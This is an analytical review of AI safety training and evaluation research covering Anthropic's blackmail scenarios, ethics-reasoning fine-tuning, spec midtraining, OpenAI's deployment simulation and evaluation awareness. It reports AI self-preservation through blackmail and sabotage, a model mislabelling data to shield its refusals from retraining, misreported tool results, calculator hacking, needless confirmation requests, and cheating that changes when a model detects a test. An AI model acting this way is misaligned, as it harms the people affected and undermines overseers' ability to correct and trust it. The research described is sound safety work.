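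Models may also differ in how they respond when a constraint conflicts with the task. A recipe that never uses the same word twice would satisfy one IFTrain constraint but would probably be hard to cook from. A model that wrote a usable recipe instead would fail the check, even if it had interpreted the constraint correctly. A low score can therefore result from a tendency to favor useful answers over strict compliance, as well as from a lack of skill.

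Researchers could test generalisation better with new constraint types that are as difficult as familiar ones and stay private until after the models' training. IFBench was private when Pyatkin and colleagues first tested models on it, but developers can now train on its constraints, as they did on IFEval's. Even a private set would cover only part of what people ask for, because many constraints in real prompts are hard to check automatically, as Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge. Tests such as *Inverse IFEval* use judge models to grade a wider range of instructions, but researchers still choose those instructions. Finding out what users need therefore also requires tests on real conversations.

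## 2025–2026: chat training applied to models that use tools

A coverage gap can also open when people start to use a model in a new way. A chat model only answers its user, while an agent can also use tools to send emails, edit files or run programs, often without anyone checking each step. Anthropic found a serious gap of this kind in its Claude 4 models. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the data meant to make those models behave well came from ordinary chats without tools. Developers could not have found the problem in logs of such chats either.

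Little of this data consisted of annotators' demonstrations. Most of it was for preference training, which has the same weakness as SFT, because nobody can judge how a model behaves in situations the training prompts don't cover.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, describes the tests that exposed the gap. In the best-known one, the model plays Alex, an AI that manages a fictional company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that the company will replace it that afternoon with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. The emails also imply that honest persuasion has failed and that the model can't reach anyone who could overrule Kyle, which leaves blackmail as the only obvious way to prevent the replacement.

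Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of 100 runs, compared with 80% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for GPT-4o. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Adding an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate only to 37%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in real use. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, and at the time Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests. But the same models normally refused harmful requests in chat, so this restraint had not fully carried over to their work as agents.

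### Three explanations

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for this behaviour. Training meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on patterns from pretraining.

They concluded that the gap in training was largely responsible. An archive of emails about an affair, a deadline and an AI facing shutdown reads like the opening of a thriller, and many AIs in science fiction resist being shut down. If the safety training barely covers such a situation, the model may continue the story the way such stories usually go.

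In a test where an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name. This suggests that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. In the same study, a base model trained on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by generic chat training, misbehaved significantly less than a model given only the chat training, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests.

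Kutasov and colleagues also point out that better safety data helped, and that misbehaviour fell further during later reinforcement learning. If the training rewarded blackmail, further training should have made the problem worse. However, they ran this reinforcement learning only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result gives little evidence about the side effects of training for other abilities. Better data could also reduce the problem whatever its cause. A training gap is a plausible main cause, but these experiments do not rule out the other two explanations as firmly as the researchers suggest.

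If they are right, an agent under threat falls back on a pattern of behaviour from pretraining that nobody wanted, whereas InstructGPT succeeded with French by falling back on a useful ability that pretraining had supplied and the demonstrations lacked.

### Demonstrations with and without reasons

To add the missing kind of demonstration, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to act unethically, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The model's average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell from 22% to 15%. That is a small improvement, given that every demonstration showed the right choice in a situation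 very similar to the tests.

The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, such as to be transparent, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training so that the trained model would learn to respond this way without them. With the best set of instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

Two of the published transcripts show the difference. In one, written without extra instructions, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats could sabotage a rival system. It reasons mainly about its goals, then declines. In the other, an AI could alter performance data that will decide whether it keeps its job. It lists its obligations, notes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to object openly to the unfair comparison.

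One possible reason for the improvement is that SFT trains the model to reproduce the whole answer. An answer that only refuses can teach the model to refuse in that type of scenario, while one that also works through the reasons gives it practice at reasoning that could lead to the right choice elsewhere. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions also encouraged the assistant to raise objections and defer to people. The number of transcripts is a less likely explanation, because a subset of the comparisons gave similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set.

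### Advice to people facing dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues next tried data that looked much less like the tests. In their "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice in a chat. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software take larger defensive actions without human approval, because attackers move faster than the staff can respond. The company introduced the approval rule after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The model declines to recommend a new limit, asks what went wrong in that incident, and suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse.

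| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Average misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good choices | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

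The advice thus worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that imitated the tests. To write it, Claude first drafted a prompt and revised it, partly to make it sound more like a real user. It then drafted an answer and rewrote it to match the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave. Most of the benefit depended on rewriting the answers. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Leaving out only the prompt revision gave a rate of 2%, within the margin of error.

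Improving the answers mattered far more here than making the prompts realistic. The size of the effect is puzzling, because Claude was told to follow the constitution even when writing the first drafts, and similar instructions had been enough to make the test-like scenarios effective. Kutasov and colleagues do not explain why the advice needed another revision.

### Tools that no task required

The researchers also changed the chat tasks they used for reinforcement learning. In most of these, a user asked for something harmful or tried to trick the model into helping. None of the tasks required a tool, but the researchers added tool definitions, which describe what each tool does and how to call it. They left the users' messages unchanged and wrote more varied system prompts, the background instructions a model receives before the user's message.

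The model improved faster on the agent tests when its training included these tasks. This fits the earlier evidence that varying a feature of the training prompts helps a model handle variation in that feature. Safety training without tool definitions gives a model no examples showing that the same standards apply when they are present. However, *Teaching Claude Why* first describes the effect as substantial and later calls it "small but significant". The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could have caused the improvement.

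### What a perfect score can hide

Training on scenarios like the test also makes the test less informative. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs in each of ten kinds of situation, and a test covers one of them. The test's 20% result is then a good estimate of the overall rate. If the developer trains on that one kind until the failures stop there but not in the other nine, the test will show 0%, but the overall rate will still be 18%. The test would also show 0% if better training had stopped the failures in all ten.

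To tell these cases apart, Kutasov and colleagues used a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests did not improve its results. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, although its training set was by far the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

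According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Haiku 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so the test was not fully held out for that model. Later models had not, but they may have encountered the scenario in pretraining, since Anthropic had published it by then. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments on models pretrained before publication. Recognising a test could strongly affect a model's behaviour. When the 2025 researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test.

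In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated deployments and found some in recent Claude models. In one task, a model had to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused, for instance because the work involved political surveillance, so "non-compliant" was the correct label. When told that developers would use this label to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. The error rate was 3.3% when it was told that developers would instead discourage whatever was labelled "compliant".

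Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and picked cases involving values that Claude models tend to defend, so these rates do not show how common the behaviour is. The failure differs from blackmail because the model seems to be protecting behaviour it treats as ethical. Training on ethical reasoning could conceivably make this more likely, though the experiments did not test that. They do show that a model can do well on the blackmail test and still misbehave when its task gives it a different kind of influence.

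### Identical demonstrations, different lessons

Besides adding examples, a developer can try to change the model's default behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, before the usual chat training. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents were not about the test. Such models kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

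*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how earlier training can affect what a model learns from demonstrations. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this paper, the model is midtrained on model-written documents that discuss a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave and why.

One experiment used demonstrations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or just opinions about cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by American values. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer cheaper options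 in areas such as art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American positions on politics and culture. The loss on the cheese conversations cannot show which explanation a model learned, since both predict the same answers.

The researchers then applied the method to agent tests like Anthropic's. The demonstrations were single-turn chats in which the assistant followed a spec about self-preservation and related topics. The "chats" column below gives results for answers that included written reasoning.

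| Model | Misbehaviour before | After chats with reasoning | After documents and chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference for Qwen2.5 and a smaller one for Qwen3. Qwen3 reached nearly zero with or without them when it was trained on enough chat demonstrations that included reasoning, so the documents may help most when demonstrations are scarce.

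Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five bare rules with two longer ones, one that explained the values behind the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

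### Independent tests and a negative result

The main evidence comes from a developer's studies of its own models, using training data that outsiders do not have. *Model Spec Midtraining* is easier to check because its researchers, who worked with Anthropic, used open models and released some of the trained models and data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a team from outside Anthropic repeated the main experiments.

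The agent results held up in the new runs. Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 44% of cases after training on the chats alone and in 6% after training on the documents first. But a few bad answers could undo much of this benefit. When the team replaced 2% of the demonstrated answers with ones that violated the spec, the rate rose to 31% with the documents and 65% without them. With 20% replaced, the documents no longer kept misbehaviour below its original level. Qwen3 was less sensitive to the bad answers.

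The cheese result was less consistent. Baines and colleagues wanted to know whether the documents changed what models learned from the cheese conversations, or just had an effect of their own. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value in question, they calculated

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither}).$$

Suppose a model favours cheaper items 50% of the time with neither kind of training, 55% with the cheese conversations and 60% with the documents. If the figure with both is 65%, the two effects have added up and the result is zero. If it is 80%, the result is 15 points, and the documents have changed what the model learned from the conversations. Across six models and two values, six of the twelve results were clearly above zero, one was marginal, and five could not be distinguished from zero. For the Llama model, the effect appeared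 with American values but not with affordability. The team had only one training run per case and had to reconstruct some of the materials, so its results are also uncertain.

A separate experiment is more directly relevant to coverage gaps. Baines and colleagues invented a charter with seven rules for assigning crews to trading ships. They trained models on documents about all seven rules but on demonstrations of only five. The models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without worked examples.

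Training on demonstrations can even make a model less likely to follow rules the demonstrations leave out. The same team wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, "Python 4", and then demonstrated four of its eight unusual rules. During training on these demonstrations, the largest model's use of the other four rules fell from about 75% to 50% on problems designed to require them. Describing a behaviour in documents can therefore narrow a coverage gap, but it is a poor substitute for demonstrating the behaviour.

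OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. They then gave both models, and a third trained on neither set, the same reasoning training and no safety training. The documents had the expected effects on multiple-choice questions similar to their content, but the three models did about equally well on average in realistic agent tests.

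On a version of the blackmail test, the model that had read about good AIs did better than the one that had read about bad AIs, as expected if models misbehave because they imitate stories about bad AIs. But OpenAI found that both did better than the model that had read neither, which fits that explanation less well. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make good behaviour a more prominent issue for a model. Their documents described fictional choices instead of explaining a set of principles, so the result does not directly contradict Anthropic's findings about its constitution.

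Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. OpenAI, also studying its own models, had more success with training on the behaviour itself. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits, and found improvements beyond the subject areas covered in training.

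## 2026: testing new models on real conversations

Researchers chose the prompts in IFBench and wrote the blackmail scenario, so both tests cover only what they thought to include. A developer whose product already has users can instead run a new model on those users' past conversations before releasing it, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) reported how well the method had forecast the behaviour of four ChatGPT models.

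### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps.

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the current model's answer.
2. The new model writes its own answer.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
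4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grading model, which checks every answer for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers with a given kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real answers, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If the old model told someone it had looked up a train time when it hadn't, the test removes that answer and gives the new model the same question. The conversations are a random sample of use, so each kind of request appears roughly as often as it does in real use. Nobody has to sort prompts into types or calculate importance weights.

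Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as sexual material or answers that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine concern the model's conduct, including failures to do what the user asked, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it or asking for needless confirmation.

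### Coverage as a question of sample size and grading

A hand-written test can cover only situations that someone has thought of. A random sample of real conversations will eventually include any situation that users already bring to the product, so a developer can improve coverage by replaying more of them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit in these experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of missing a failure that rare. Even a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

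A larger sample helps only if the grader can tell failures from harmless answers. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000 answers, more than the rate Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 after release on extremist content (4.6) or self-harm (3.7). Comparing the forecast with the rate after release would not expose the mistake, because the same grader produces both numbers. An accurate forecast therefore shows that the simulation resembled real use, but the grader still has to be checked against human judgement. OpenAI had validated these graders for its earlier safety reports.

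New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still to detect, because nobody has written grading instructions for them. The only one the researchers know of from this period is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. They established after the release that their audit would have found it beforehand. For GPT-5.4, they calculated that an audit of 700,000 real conversations should reveal any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption, because it is only one behaviour and was fairly common.

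### Hard prompts and representative samples

OpenAI's existing safety tests include Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The set is an efficient way to check whether a new model still fails in known ways, but it is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure because it overrepresents requests that gave older models trouble. For example, GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% of the set's prompts about violent wrongdoing, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in real use the failure rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers.

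Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with hard prompts on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

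There were only thirteen cases, and one category strongly affects the result. Three of the six misses for the hard prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed on any hard prompt, so those prompts could not predict a change. Without that category, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When small changes also count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

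The researchers also used the hard prompts to forecast actual rates for GPT-5.4, by fitting a line for each category to the three earlier models' results. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate in six of nine categories. The gap was clearest for non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed on none of the hard prompts. The fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation predicted 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. A model can get a perfect score on a test made of old failures and still fail in similar ways elsewhere, as with the blackmail test after training on similar scenarios.

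### Where the forecasts failed

A developer could also forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories and no better on average. The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

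| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

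The forecast for invented tool results was very accurate. With it, OpenAI would have expected a threefold increase that it couldn't have predicted from the old rate. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and assuming no change would have been closer.

The researchers point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that forecast in eight. This comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where the no-change forecast was off by at least that factor. In the other nine categories, the simulation was closer in three. A developer doesn't know before release which categories will change that much.

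OpenAI reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 overall, and Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model is answering. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates show a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change.

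The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they found two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts. Correcting the mistakes made the simulation look worse, and they reported only the corrected comparison in the main results. They say the advantage over hard prompts, which was statistically significant after the corrections, should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

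### Changed prompts or an unrealistic test

A forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed since the old conversations, or because the new model behaves differently in the simulation than in the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release period. Let $r(5.4)$ be the real rate of some misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and $r(5.4 \to Y)$ the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from model $Y$'s time. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then

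$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right shows the effect of changed conversations, since the model and test environment stay the same. The second shows the effect of the test environment, since the conversations come from the same period. These effects can partly cancel. If changed conversations make the forecast 1.6 times too high and the environment halves it, the forecast is only 20% too low.

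The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main reason was a difference, which they have since fixed, between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT.

The harassment figures are an example of this kind of steady bias. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had rates of about 37 per 100,000, while their real rates were 56 and 63. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by the proportional change seen in the simulation could correct for this, and gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4 instead of 36.5. But across the nine kinds of harmful content in the hard-prompt comparison, this correction would have improved five forecasts and made four worse, so a constant bias can't explain all the error.

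Tool use is a harder problem. When a model searches the web or edits a file, its next step depends on the result, and the websites and files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

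A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the tool simulator both used GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

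### WildChat as a stand-in for recent use

Outside researchers, who don't have access to ChatGPT's private conversations, can replay public ones from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

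The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three of the models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of cases, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to decide whether a new model is slightly safer than the last.

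Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools or longer tasks, such as inventing tool results or promising to work in the background, as for the rest. That figure must use a different scale from their other averages, because the six are among eight kinds of misaligned conduct for which they give an average error of only 3.6 times. A few rates close to zero may have inflated the larger figure. A second measure, which allows for small counts, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so they offer few chances to see how a model handles a long task.

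These results suggest that people's use of models has changed much faster for some purposes than for others. The topics people bring to ChatGPT changed a good deal between 2024 and 2025, yet prompts two to three years old still predicted failure rates in ordinary conversation roughly correctly. A change of topic affects such a forecast only if models misbehave more or less often on the new topics than on the old ones. The old prompts predict failures in work with tools poorly, and weighting them differently would not help much if the log contains almost none of the long tasks people now give to models.

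But WildChat's errors reflect more than changes in use. Its users were unusual from the start, and even recent conversations gave an average error of a factor of 1.75, partly because of the test environment. Over shorter periods, Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. Changes in users' requests may explain some of this, but OpenAI also altered the models' background instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think it may be better to use only the most recent conversations.

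Public logs also let researchers compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer showed any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit for serious misbehaviour, and the two tests ranked them almost identically. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios, while WildChat consists largely of brief everyday chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect a model's general quality. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which would produce similar rankings even if the tests measured different things. Another concern is that an OpenAI model was judging OpenAI's competitors, although the ranking hardly changed with an older OpenAI model as judge.

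### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over invented scenarios is that they look like real use. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, even a large and varied test can give misleading results.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 98.9–100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests. Many of the conventional tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions, and the comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. The gap between replayed conversations and a carefully made test is therefore probably smaller. GPT-5.2 also continued its own earlier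 conversations in this experiment. In a real forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found that models get better at detecting tests with each generation. Anthropic compared runs that Claude Opus 4 stated were real with runs that it stated were tests, but the more often a model suspects a test, the fewer runs remain for such a comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes a broader problem in its tests of models before release. Its article *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind the article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*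 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a model's choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

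The effect can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae, the test measured whether models respect warnings, and all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models that correctly guessed the test's purpose succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the warning as the trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, whether correctly or not, changed its behaviour substantially.

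A small experiment with a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task, saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's went only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 could cheat about a fifth as often in a test it recognises as it otherwise would.

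Replaying real conversations may not keep models from recognising tests for long. Infobae reports that in December 2026, OpenAI warned that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that even a replayed conversation is a test. Anthropic also builds some of its test scenarios from real internal transcripts. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its measurements show.

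### Who and what the conversations leave out

The main study measured misbehaviour, but an honest and harmless answer can still fail to give users what they need. OpenAI notes that the method could estimate how often a model shows any given behaviour, so a developer could use it to count answers that ignore a word limit or misread a request. But the grader would have to guess what the user wanted, as InstructGPT's annotators did. The user's next message in the log might help, since people often complain when an answer is wrong. However, that message responds to the old model's answer, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted to the new one.

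For the same reason, the simulation covers only one answer at a time. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Simulating more turns also requires a simulated user, and the simulators that Mehri and colleagues tested behaved quite differently from real people.

The ChatGPT sample also didn't cover all uses of the product. It left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, Codex, temporary chats, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. For technical reasons, it also left out every conversation with an attached file, so a question about a contract could be included if the user pasted the contract into the chat but not if they uploaded it. The Codex experiment used only OpenAI's own employees, whose requests are unlikely to match those of other programmers.

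Replaying conversations cannot test a model on requests that nobody makes. Someone who tried ChatGPT in Welsh, got poor answers and gave up will not appear in next month's conversations, and neither will someone who never signed up because the product seemed useless for their work. The forecast would be the same whether the new model served them well or badly. To find out what they need, a developer would have to ask people who don't use the product.
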